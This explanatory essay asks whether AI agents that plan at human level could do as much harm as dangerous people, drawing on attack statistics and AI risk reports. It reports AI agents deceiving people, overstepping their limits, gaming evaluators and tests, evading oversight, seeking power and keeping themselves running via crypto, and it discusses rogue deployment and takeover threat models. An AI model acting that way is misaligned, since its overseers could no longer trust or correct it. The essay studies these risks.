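# Could AI agents that plan as well as people do as much harm as dangerous people?

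## What does it mean for an AI agent to match a person's capacity for harm?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, choosing and carrying out a series of actions towards a goal. Companies sell agents that write software, search the web and deal with customers, and some of their jobs now last many hours. People with ordinary human abilities have sometimes done great harm, and an agent that planned and acted about as well as they did might do comparable harm. This worry is narrower than the one in much of the older writing on the dangers of AI, which concerned machines far more intelligent than any human being. Whether an agent could do comparable harm depends a good deal on what "as well as" and "comparable" mean, and people who argue about it often mean different things by these terms.

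### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, the model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding ordinary software, known as scaffolding or a harness, that connects the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

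In each round of the loop, the model receives the goal and a record of what has happened so far. It produces some reasoning and then a request in a fixed format, such as a request to run a command. The scaffolding runs the command, adds the result to the record, and sends the record back to the model for the next round. The loop ends when the model signals that the job is finished or when it reaches a stopping condition set by the developer, such as a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic calls a system an "agent" only if the model directs this process, and a "workflow" if a programmer has fixed the order of the steps. Nobody can tell in advance from an agent's code what steps it will take, though this is largely possible with a workflow.

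The growing record can fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the window. Developers work around the limit by letting the agent keep notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of files that the company's model, Claude, can create, read, update and delete, and that persists between sessions. In a later session, the agent has only what it wrote down earlier.

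Agency of this kind comes in degrees. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues break it into four components: how complex the system's goals are, how complex its environment is, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and how far it can work without supervision. They distinguish agency from consciousness and self-motivation, so a system could score highly on every component while pursuing only the goals people gave it.

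### A harmless task from start to finish

OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a test in which Codex, the company's coding agent, worked through the loop for about 25 hours without interruption. The tester gave it an empty project folder, full access and a single assignment, to build a design tool in which several people can draw and edit layouts together. Codex used about 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and produced about 30,000 lines of code.

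The agent had to plan from the start. The tester had written a specification with the goals, the things to leave alone, some hard constraints and the checks that the finished program had to pass. The agent's first task, set in the opening prompt, was to turn this document into a plan of milestones, each small enough to complete in one pass and each with its own tests. Within a milestone, the agent still had to work out which parts of the code to change. It also had to revise its work, running the tests after each milestone and, under a rule in the plan file, fixing any failure before moving on. The plan file also recorded past decisions so that the agent would not switch back and forth between two designs. A separate status file listed what was finished and what came next, so the tester could leave for hours and still find out what had happened.

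Other developers' set-ups differ in detail. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes plan files as "living documents" and reports that a very similar file enabled a run of more than seven hours from a single prompt. Anthropic has divided the work among three separate agents: a planner, a generator and an evaluator, over sessions of several hours.

The 25-hour run was reported by OpenAI, which makes the product. The report covers one attempt, and OpenAI says the result was not ready for production. The conditions also favored the agent, because a person supplied the goal and the definition of success, and automatic tests quickly showed whether a step had worked. Few harmful projects would provide such fast and reliable feedback, and in many of them other people would be trying to stop the work.

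### Human-level planning

From here on, human-level planning means the ability to form, carry out and revise plans about as well as a competent adult, over days to years. The range extends to years because a person who sets out to do serious damage may have to raise money, win trust or wait for an opening. The Codex run included all of these planning activities, but on a small scale and at the short end of the range. Researchers usually express how close agents have come as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate.

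This definition doesn't specify an agent's other abilities. A system might plan about as well as an adult, remember every document it had stored and write faster than any typist, yet be unable to fold a shirt. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the abilities of current AI systems "jagged". When they wrote it, leading systems answered graduate-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

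AI agents are also better at some kinds of planning than others. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied the most capable agents inside four AI companies in early 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did significantly worse at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary. Fraud and sabotage depend on those skills. An agent might therefore be better than most people at one kind of planning but worse at the kind that harm tends to require, and calling it "human-level" would hide the difference.

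Weakness in some areas does not make a system safe either. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, draws a comparison with war, in which numbers, technology, morale, communications and supply all matter and an army can be stronger overall without leading in every one. Similarly, a dangerous system needs the right mix of abilities for competing with people over resources, and it can have that mix without irrelevant skills such as making bagels. The essay imagines a system that has a far more accurate picture of the world than a human and works a hundred times faster, so its scenarios show little about human-level agents, but the point about the mix of abilities still applies to them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likewise counts planning as only one of three properties that make a system worth worrying about.

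### Capacity, propensity and opportunity

Capacity for harm is the most harm an actor could do if it tried. Propensity is how likely the actor is to attempt harm when it has the capacity and the chance. Opportunity is the access, permissions and weak safeguards that let an attempt succeed. An anaesthetist, for example, has the training, drugs and access to kill a patient on any working day, but patients are quite safe because hardly any anaesthetist would try.

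A lack of opportunity can also keep risk low. Nintil gives the example of its powerful AI system, in effect a small data centre, stranded in the Amazon jungle, where it could do nothing of interest. Bengio and colleagues compare a customer-service chatbot with an AI system that has access to cloud computing. Unlike the chatbot, the second system has opportunities to create new computing resources or copy a model elsewhere.

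A rough formula shows how the factors combine:

expected harm per occasion = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

Suppose one actor could do 1,000 units of harm, but makes an attempt on only one occasion in a million and succeeds in one attempt out of ten. Its expected harm is 0.0001 units per occasion. A petty vandal who can do only one unit of harm, but who tries on one occasion in ten and succeeds half the time, has an expected harm of 0.05 units per occasion, 500 times as much. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why low expected harm per occasion is only partly reassuring. An agent with the same figures as the first actor that meets a million such occasions a day would do 100 units of expected harm daily. The average also doesn't show how severe a rare success would be, which in this case is 1,000 units of harm at once.

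The factors also affect one another. A capable agent may be able to increase its own opportunity, for instance by getting round a restriction on its access. Bengio and colleagues report that models regularly identify test prompts as tests. This makes propensity hard to measure, because good behaviour under test may reveal little about behaviour elsewhere.

Investigators already assess the factors separately, under slightly different names. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses "means, motive and opportunity", a phrase from criminal law, to assess whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the companies'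 countermeasures. The companies could withdraw silently and redact non-public information about themselves, so the finding rests on evidence they agreed to release. It is still more useful than a verdict of "dangerous" or "safe" because it identifies the main limit as capacity, which METR expected to grow within months.

### One agent, many copies, all of humanity

"Human-level agents are dangerous" can mean at least three different claims. They differ enormously in scale, and evidence for a smaller one may do little to support a larger one. In the table below, a copy is one running instance of a model. Many copies share the same trained weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

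| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| One agent could match one dangerous person | The harm that lone people have done and the obstacles that stopped them from doing more; whether an agent can finish equally long projects without a human helper; incidents in which a single agent caused damage |
| Many copies could match a criminal group or a state | How many copies the available chips and money can run; whether copies divide work and stay coordinated; whether they all make the same mistakes; how much of a group's power comes from planning and how much from weapons, territory and loyalty |
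| AI systems together could overpower humanity | Whether AI systems could hold out against organised resistance; whether they could keep power stations and computers running without people; whether the defenders would have comparable AI systems on their side |

The essay *How dangerous is human-level AI?* examines why no human being has ever taken over the world, and whether the same reasons would hold back an AI system that understands the world and plans at a human level. Some of these reasons apply less to AI. Relentless ambition exhausts people, but software need not tire. Anyone can die in an accident, and a lone AI system is at first even more fragile because deleting its files would destroy it, but it becomes much harder to stop once it can copy itself. Competition would still hold an AI system back, because rivals take most opportunities first and tend to unite against anyone who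 grows too strong. If one human-level system exists, many more probably do, all competing for the same opportunities.

The essay concludes that human-level AI ranges from less dangerous than an individual person to more dangerous, depending on the circumstances. That supports the claim about one agent. The essay also gives a strong reason to doubt the claim about humanity, since a merely human-level system that killed everyone would have no one left to keep the electricity on and replace broken hard drives. The argument assumes a system that single-mindedly pursues a goal without human values, so it doesn't show how likely such a system is to arise.

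Having many AI agents might change the answer. A commenter on the essay imagines world conquest as a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of stopping the attempt, and suggests that among a thousand ambitious AI systems one might get through. With those numbers, a single attempt succeeds about four times in 100,000, and the chance that at least one of a thousand succeeds is about 4%. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful for copies with the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses. It also leaves out cooperation, which is central to the argument by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, that human-level systems could defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

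None of the claims simply follows from another. Many copies of an agent might match a fraud ring through volume, even if each were less able than a competent fraudster. But a group of agents equal to a state would face all the other states, and no state has yet overpowered the rest of humanity.

### How the harm comes about

The same damage can have very different origins. In misuse, a person who intends harm directs an AI system to do it, and the agent adds to that person's capacity. The person need not own the agent. A human chooses the harm both in what Shavit and colleagues call abuse, where somebody uses an agent for harmful purposes, and in what they call vulnerability, where an attacker takes over or undermines someone else's agent.

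An agent may also pursue something harmful that nobody asked for. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways in which training can produce such misaligned behaviour. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. Second, the system may learn the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This mistake was harmless, but the agent pursued the wrong goal competently, and the same fault could cause harm in a more capable agent with a worse goal.

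In a blunder, nobody intends harm. Shavit and colleagues describe a hypothetical shopping assistant whose user tells it to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

Better planning should make an agent's blunders rarer, although people who come to trust the agent may give it wider permissions and so make the remaining blunders more harmful. It also makes an agent more effective at causing harm when a malicious user directs it or when it has picked up a harmful goal. These categories overlap. METR found that agents on hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to have finished it. In those cases, a person had set the goal and the agent had chosen forbidden means of pursuing it. Misuse can also lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably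 direct, correct or stop an AI system, if someone deliberately instructs the system to escape oversight.

*How dangerous is human-level AI?* argues that AI would already be dangerous at human level, because individual people can be dangerous and software has advantages over them. Nintil agrees that AI could pose a serious risk without science-fiction powers. Bengio and colleagues describe sceptics who reject catastrophic scenarios, either because they think AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or because they think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. The two sides disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them.

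## How much harm have people done, and what limited them?

The cases below are extreme, and range from attackers who worked entirely alone to governments with armies and officials. All terrorist attacks in Western countries in 2025 killed 57 people in total, according to Human Progress' *Key Findings of the Global Terrorism Index 2026 report*. Several of the people described here killed more than that in a single day, so an AI agent that matched them would be as harmful as some of the worst human beings and far more harmful than an ordinary criminal. Death tolls miss much of the damage that spies and cyberattacks can do, so the cases also include one spy and one cyberattack.

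### People acting alone

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian far-right extremist, set off a bomb outside government offices in Oslo and then attacked a Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya. He killed 77 people and injured more than 300. The bomb killed eight, and he shot most of the rest in a little over an hour. He had spent about two years on practical preparations. He had no accomplices who could have reported him.

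The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them by himself. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attack took only weeks to prepare, but it also required about two decades of professional experience and a job that gave Ivins access to anthrax.

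That would make Ivins a trusted insider as well as a lone attacker. An insider doesn't have to create an opportunity for harm, because an employer has already provided one. On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew an airliner into the French Alps. He killed the other 149 people on board, almost twice as many as Breivik killed, after preparing for days instead of years. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the September 11 attacks to keep hijackers out, which also made it harder for the captain to get back in.

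Other insiders do their damage slowly. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to the Soviet Union and then to Russia from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. He identified people secretly working for the United States, and the Soviet authorities executed at least ten of them. His spying needed little technical skill, but he had to keep up an ordinary working life under scrutiny from professional investigators for almost nine years, during which he passed two lie-detector tests. He also depended on a government that wanted his information and had the police and prisons to act on it.

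### Small groups and states

More people and money do not reliably make an attack deadlier. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers, trained scientists and large funds, and it worked on chemical weapons for about two years. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 14 people, including one who died in 2020, though *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* (Clauset and Young) puts the number killed or injured at over 5,000. Breivik, acting alone with simpler weapons, killed more than five times as many people as the sarin attack. The cult had put its people and money into weapons that were very hard to make and use, including biological weapons that it tried and failed to make.

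The September 11 hijackers did far more harm with fewer people. Nineteen men killed nearly 3,000 people in 2001. The attacks took more than two years to plan and cost roughly half a million dollars. The terrorist organisation al-Qaeda chose the men and paid for their training. The plan depended heavily on surprise, which lasted little more than an hour. Passengers on the fourth plane learned of the other attacks by telephone and fought back, and the plane crashed in a field short of its target.

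States and mass movements have killed far more people. Between April and July 1994, extremists in Rwanda's government, army and militias organised the murder of the country's Tutsi minority. Estimates of the death toll range from about 500,000 to 800,000. The organisers had spent well over a year arming militias and spreading propaganda, and around 200,000 people probably took part in the killing. That is about three or four deaths for each participant, compared with more than 150 for each September 11 hijacker. The death toll was so high because so many people took part, most of them using simple weapons.

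A few people can do a lot of damage with software. In June 2017, after months of preparation, Russian military intelligence launched NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world and made their computers unusable. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. American prosecutors later charged six Russian officers over this and other attacks, but the officers also had a state that paid them and kept them out of reach of foreign courts. No deaths have been firmly linked to NotPetya, so it is a poor guide to how many people a small team could kill.

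### How large can an attack get?

Estimating how often large attacks happen requires data on many attacks, not just a few famous ones. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) used a database of more than 28,000 terrorist events in 187 countries since 1968. About 9,100 of them killed someone. The average deadly attack killed 4.35 people, while the September 11 attack on New York killed 2,749, more than 600 times the average.

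Many familiar quantities, such as adult height, cluster around an average, and nobody is even twice as tall as the average person. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if American heights instead followed the kind of distribution they found for attacks, nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A distribution that produces such extreme values fairly often has a heavy tail.

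The particular distribution is a power law, in which the frequency of attacks falls as a fixed power of the number of deaths:

frequency of attacks that kill x people ∝ x^(−α)

Clauset and colleagues estimated the exponent α at 2.38 for attacks that killed at least 12 people. A later paper, *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013), analyzed 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 and used an exponent of 2.4 for those that killed at least ten people. With that exponent, attacks that kill exactly twice as many people are about 5.3 times rarer (2^2.4 ≈ 5.3).

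For the worst case, the more useful measure is how many attacks kill at least a given number of people. Adding up the curve from that number onwards lowers the exponent by one, to 1.4. Attacks that kill at least 100 people are then about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least ten, since 10^1.4 ≈ 25, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are about 25 times rarer again. The frequency falls steadily, with no sharp drop at a natural maximum. If the curve continued without limit, the deadliest 1% of these severe attacks would account for about 27% of the deaths. Years of moderate death tolls are therefore weak evidence about the next disaster, and the worst attack so far is a poor estimate of the worst one possible.

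Clauset and Woodard asked whether September 11 was a freak event by this standard. They removed the New York attack from the data and drew thousands of random samples from the attacks that remained. They fitted a curve to each sample and calculated the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the one they had removed. On the power law, each deadly attack had a chance of about 0.000027 of reaching that size. Over 13,274 attacks, this gives:

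1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274 ≈ 0.30

Two other heavy-tailed curves that also fitted the data gave chances of 11% and 19%, and a version of the power law with a flexible starting point gave 35%. The estimates vary widely because the data include so few very large attacks. The second deadliest, a 2007 truck bombing in Iraq, killed about 500 people. Still, September 11 did not look like an outlier among terrorist attacks under any of these models.

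For 2012 to 2021, the same method gave a 19–46% chance of another attack of that size somewhere in the world if the number of attacks stayed at its 2007 level, and a 4–12% chance if there were a fifth as many. A single decade could hardly confirm or refute a forecast this wide, but the forecast shows how strongly the chance of a catastrophe depends on the number of attacks.

The calculation treats attacks as independent draws from one unchanging worldwide process. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, which introduces a published discussion of the work, reports that other statisticians questioned this assumption. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) notes that the pattern holds when researchers separate attacks by type of weapon, but not when they separate them by region or tactic. It proposes that terrorist cells merge and break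 apart, with larger cells carrying out deadlier attacks. This model predicts an exponent of 2.5, close to the observed value. If this model is right, the heavy tail comes partly from how people group together, and the most harm a lone attacker could do might be lower.

The tolls of wars seem to have heavy tails too. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) estimates that the true average toll of violent conflict is probably at least three times the average in the historical record, because the record contains too few of the very largest conflicts. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) fits power laws to two recent wars, but it assumes that form without testing how well it fits, so it adds little independent support.

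### Why most plots fail

Statistics on attacks leave out most of the people who tried to carry one out and failed. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), from a research consortium at the University of Maryland, includes them in its count of 121 plots against the United States between 1993 and 2017. Only 15 plots succeeded completely, and another 10 in part. Outsiders, usually the police or the FBI, wholly or partly foiled 82% of the plots. In 16 cases, the plot failed because the plotters made a mechanical mistake or changed their minds.

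Surveillance was the main reason that 36% of the foiled plots failed, and informants were the main reason for another 29%. Tip-offs from the community accounted for 14% and tip-offs from relatives for 3%. The authorities often found out very early. In 61 of the 114 plots with enough information, they found out while the plotters were still telling others what they intended. They stopped 34 of these before the plotters had got beyond trying to acquire the means to carry them out.

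Secrecy therefore gives people who really act alone a large advantage. Two-thirds of the American plots had only one would-be attacker, but many of them were in contact with supposed sympathisers, some of whom were undercover officers. Only 14% of the plots came from attackers with neither outside guidance nor face-to-face contact with fellow conspirators. Of the attackers START classed as definite or possible "lone wolves", 63% had some success, compared with about a fifth of all plots. More recently, the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026) reported that lone attackers in the West were three times as likely to succeed as groups of two or more.

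Completed terrorist attacks often do very little harm. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) counts 45 attacks in the EU in 2025, of which 22 were completed, 20 were foiled and three failed. The completed attacks killed six people. Half of the completed attacks were left-wing or anarchist attacks, mostly on buildings and vehicles, that hurt nobody. Lone attackers carried out 12 of the 22, usually with a blade. Europol suggests that such simple methods may reflect inexperience or the lack of a network to supply resources and guidance. An attacker who works alone avoids detection but also gives up the help that a larger attack would need.

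These failure rates are uncertain, because some errors make them too high and others too low. Some American plots reached their final stage only because undercover officers supplied fake weapons, and it is hard to know whether those plotters would have managed anything without that help. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) notes that organisations studying terrorism trials consider official claims about foiled plots exaggerated. But the Christian Science Monitor's *Terrorism in America* describes the work of researchers who found 109 failed plots and warned that the main databases omit many such plots. No count includes plots that went undiscovered because the plotter quietly gave up, so the share of people who form an intention to kill and then succeed is probably lower than any of these figures suggests.

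### What holds people back

Even loyal accomplices can expose a plot, because they talk to friends, buy things and send messages. *Stopping Domestic Terror*, in The American Prospect, notes that communication between conspirators is often what alerts the authorities. The risk grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 5% chance of giving the plot away, independently of the others. A lone attacker then has a 95% chance of staying hidden, a group of five has a 77% chance, a group of nineteen has a 38% chance, and a group of a hundred has less than a 1% chance. Real groups can do better by telling most members very little, as al-Qaeda did, but that makes it harder for members to coordinate or correct one another's mistakes. So it matters a great deal whether AI agents could do without human accomplices.

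Few people also have both the skill and the desire to do great harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that one person in 10,000 had the training and access for some very destructive act, and one in 100,000 wanted to commit it. If the two traits were independent, about eight of the world's eight billion people would have both. They probably aren't independent, because years of study and steady work tend to filter out people who are violent or unstable, and a good career gives a person something to lose. Lubitz was an exception, as was Ivins if he was guilty. Motives also vary from person to person, but they may not vary between copies of a single AI model.

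A long project gives a plotter time to run out of money, fall ill, lose the will to continue or let go of a grievance. At every stage, fear of punishment probably restrains most people who expect to go on living among others. It did not stop Lubitz or the September 11 hijackers, who meant to die, and it can do little to restrain officials whose own government protects them.

The main limit on the very largest harms has been the need for other people's obedience. No organiser of the Rwandan genocide could have personally killed more than a tiny fraction of the victims. The organisers relied on soldiers, militia members, local officials and neighbours who followed orders or joined in, and the killing would have slowed wherever enough of them refused. In August 1991, for example, when hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, commanders of an elite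 KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. NotPetya did not need mass obedience, because the program did the work that would otherwise have required many people.

### Could technology loosen the limits?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that people may have survived partly because of luck in which technologies turned out to be possible. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

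A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have such weapons. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Hardly anyone would want to destroy a city, but among billions of people some would, out of hatred, for revenge or extortion, or just to see what would happen. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Almost none of them have the means today. The danger is that a technology could give the means to so many people that some of this group would be among them.

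He hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from acting, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade.

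In this argument, a weapon that is harder to make can be just as dangerous if it is more destructive. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who could build one small nuclear device in a year. If this were possible, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could in a year produce a disease that killed billions, a single success would be enough to bring down civilisation, and he expects that this would probably happen within a few years. He points out that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

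The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see data showing that small groups and individuals are becoming more destructive over time. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global risks, who had looked for a trend in the damage done by small actors and found no strong one. Weapons have become far more lethal, but by Sandberg's figures an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon have about the same lethality per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

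The work on terrorism partly supports Hanson. Clauset and Woodard found a similar chance of a very large attack when they used only data from before September 11, which suggests that the underlying risk had not changed dramatically over a few decades. But Kelly's claim looks too strong. With modern technology, one pilot can kill hundreds of people, and someone replying to Hanson's post pointed out that a person who steals a nuclear weapon would not have to pay what it cost to build.

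A deeper problem with using the record against Bostrom is that he does not claim small actors have been growing deadlier. He also treats the truth of his hypothesis as an open question. The record would look steady even if people were about to draw a black ball. Because attack sizes have a heavy tail, a real change in the risk could take decades to show up in the figures. Hanson's evidence counts against a gradual trend already under way, but it cannot rule out a sudden change.

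A commenter in the online discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* objects that the urn image makes disaster seem inevitable as long as people keep drawing, although Bostrom himself does not say so. Inventions also change the effects of other inventions. For example, a vaccine or a better detector might arrive before the weapon it guards against. Bostrom allows for this when he describes vulnerabilities that close once an affordable defence exists.

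AI agents could increase the harm people do just by supplying skills that malicious people lack. Europol reports that terrorists have used AI applications for preliminary research before attacks, and warns that modern technology is lowering the barriers to sophisticated attacks, even for people acting alone. The six deaths from attacks in the EU in 2025 suggest that few attackers there have benefited much from such technology so far.

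### The human yardstick

The table lists the harm done in the cases above and the people and time it took. These people may have been able to do more harm than they did, and for terrorist attacks the heavy tail is a reason to expect that worse is possible. The head counts leave out the colleagues, suppliers and institutions that unknowingly helped.

| Actor | Harm done | People involved | Preparation | Main limits |
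|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker | 5 deaths (anthrax letters, if the FBI was right that one person sent them); 77 deaths (Breivik) | 1 | Weeks to about two years | One person's skills, materials and stamina |
| Trusted insider | 149 deaths (Germanwings); at least 10 executions (Ames) | 1, plus a foreign state in the case of Ames | Days for the crash; almost nine years of spying | Access to only one organisation's systems or secrets; the need to keep its trust |
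| Small group | 14 deaths and thousands of injuries (Aum Shinrikyo); nearly 3,000 deaths (September 11) | 19 hijackers with an organisation behind them; a cult of thousands | About two years or more | Leaks, technical failure, victims who fight back |
| State or mass movement | 500,000 to 800,000 deaths (Rwanda); over $10 billion in damage (NotPetya) | About 200,000 killers; a small military team for NotPetya | Months to more than a year | Obedience of many people for mass killing; the reaction of other states |

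## Which capabilities would an AI agent need to do as much harm?

Some of the most harmful people of recent decades had very different skills. Andreas Lubitz could fly an airliner, Aldrich Ames could deceive his colleagues for years, and the Russian officers behind NotPetya could write destructive software. But they could all choose an aim, plan the steps towards it and carry them out. Writers on what would make an AI agent dangerous tend to treat this ability as central, but they disagree about what else the agent would need.

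### How planning turns skills into danger

Joe Carlsmith set out his three properties in a 2022 report on existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's future prospects. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some of the tasks that give people real power, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy or persuasion. It has agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans for achieving objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model represents reasonably accurately the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and its surroundings.

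Imagine an agent that organises a conference. It needs skill to write a letter that wins over sponsors. It needs planning to book the venue before it writes the letter, because sponsors will ask for a date. With strategic awareness, it also recognises that a bigger budget would make every later step easier, and that there will be no conference if somebody suspends its account. The agent now has reasons to collect money and avoid suspension, even though nothing has made it hostile, and it would have the same reasons if its task were completely different. Power helps with almost any objective, so Carlsmith expects systems that plan well and understand power to seek it by default.

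An AI system that has a skill but can't plan uses it only when somebody asks. One that can plan can combine skills, using the result of each step to carry out the next, and can get what it lacks from others. In the online essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, benwr notes that an AI system doesn't have to be good at handling a Rubik's Cube if it can pay or persuade a human to solve one.

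Benwr wants people to stop watching for "artificial general intelligence" and to watch for agents that are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. This skill has at least three parts:

- modelling and predicting the world, especially individual people and groups
- social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building
- planning and gathering resources over years, and adjusting the plan as circumstances change

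Benwr claims that AI agents won't pose existential risks until they become "strategically human-level", and probably will soon afterwards. People with strategic ability tend to be outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen.

A commenter objected that a small agent on a laptop, with hardly any money, would achieve little whatever its goals were. Benwr replied that strategic power depends on the situation, so an agent passes the threshold only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups. This answers the objection but mixes ability with opportunity. The same model could fall far short of the threshold one day and pass it the next because somebody had given it $10 billion. Another commenter pointed out that people will use AI to improve their own strategy, which raises the threshold and might keep AI agents from reaching it. Benwr agreed this was possible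 but didn't rely on it, because AI systems could adopt many of the same improvements.

Strategy may also matter less than benwr thinks. A contributor to the online discussion *Maybe we could call this something like “Strategic Determinism”* expects narrow training to produce many of the gains that people associate with great strategy. The contributor thinks building a large program depends more on keeping track of a lot of context than on being a great strategist. If that is right, an agent could become very effective at attacking or defending software while remaining a poor judge of people.

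Carlsmith and benwr both ask what it would take to threaten humanity as a whole, so their thresholds are set for much more harm than any one person has done. Lubitz did not outperform the best humans at anything, and Ames needed little technical skill. To match either of them, an agent would need one relevant skill, the ability to plan for the length of the project and enough awareness to see who might stop it. It would also need a position like theirs, which skill does not guarantee.

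### What two expert reports put on the list

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities that could help an AI system escape human control. They define each by the system's observable behaviour, without assuming that the system is conscious. One is theory of mind, the ability to infer and predict what people believe, want and think. Another is situational awareness, the ability to use information about oneself and one's circumstances, for example to recognise a test.

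*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) contains a second list, which came out of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries. This list gives more weight to money, hacking and AI research, all of which could help a system to grow.

| Type of ability | Carlsmith | Benwr | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus |
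|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and acting alone | Agentic planning | Planning over years | Agentic capabilities | Autonomous action and planning |
| Understanding people and its own position | Strategic awareness | Predicting people and groups | Theory of mind; situational awareness | — |
| Influencing people | Persuasion, as one form of advanced capability | Persuasion, manipulation, delegation, coalition building | Persuasion; deception | Persuasion |
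| Getting round oversight | — | — | Oversight evasion | Oversight evasion |
| Surviving and growing | — | Gathering resources | Replication and adaptation | Earning or seizing money and computing power |
| Technical work | Research and engineering, as forms of advanced capability | — | — | Cyberattacks; AI research and development |

Planning and persuasion appear in every column. The two expert reports add oversight evasion because they focus on conflicts in which people are trying to regain control. Neither list of abilities that undermine control includes biology. A pathogen would help an agent injure people, but the lists mainly cover abilities that would keep an agent running and beyond people's control.

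Bengio and colleagues conclude that the systems they reviewed showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Agents consistently failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. A system would also have to combine several capabilities in sequence and over long periods in the real world. Experts disagree about which combination of capabilities would be enough, and how much of each a system would need.

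This assessment rests on evidence published before December 2025. The Singapore Consensus repeated in July 2026 that current capabilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control", but it cites the *International AI Safety Report* for this, so it adds little independent support. However, the Consensus also describes highly autonomous, goal-directed systems as an imminent concern and points to existing agents that earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. It reports "credible fears" among scientists that some agents could soon spread through computer networks like an invasive species.

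Even if the verdict still holds, it concerns a loss of control so complete that, as both groups define it, people have no clear path to regaining control. Nobody in the human cases came close to that. The Norwegian police arrested Breivik on the day of his attack, the FBI eventually caught Ames, and Lubitz died in the crash he caused. An agent that couldn't escape human control could still do as much damage as one of them before somebody switched it off.

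### How good are AI systems at each part?

#### Persuasion

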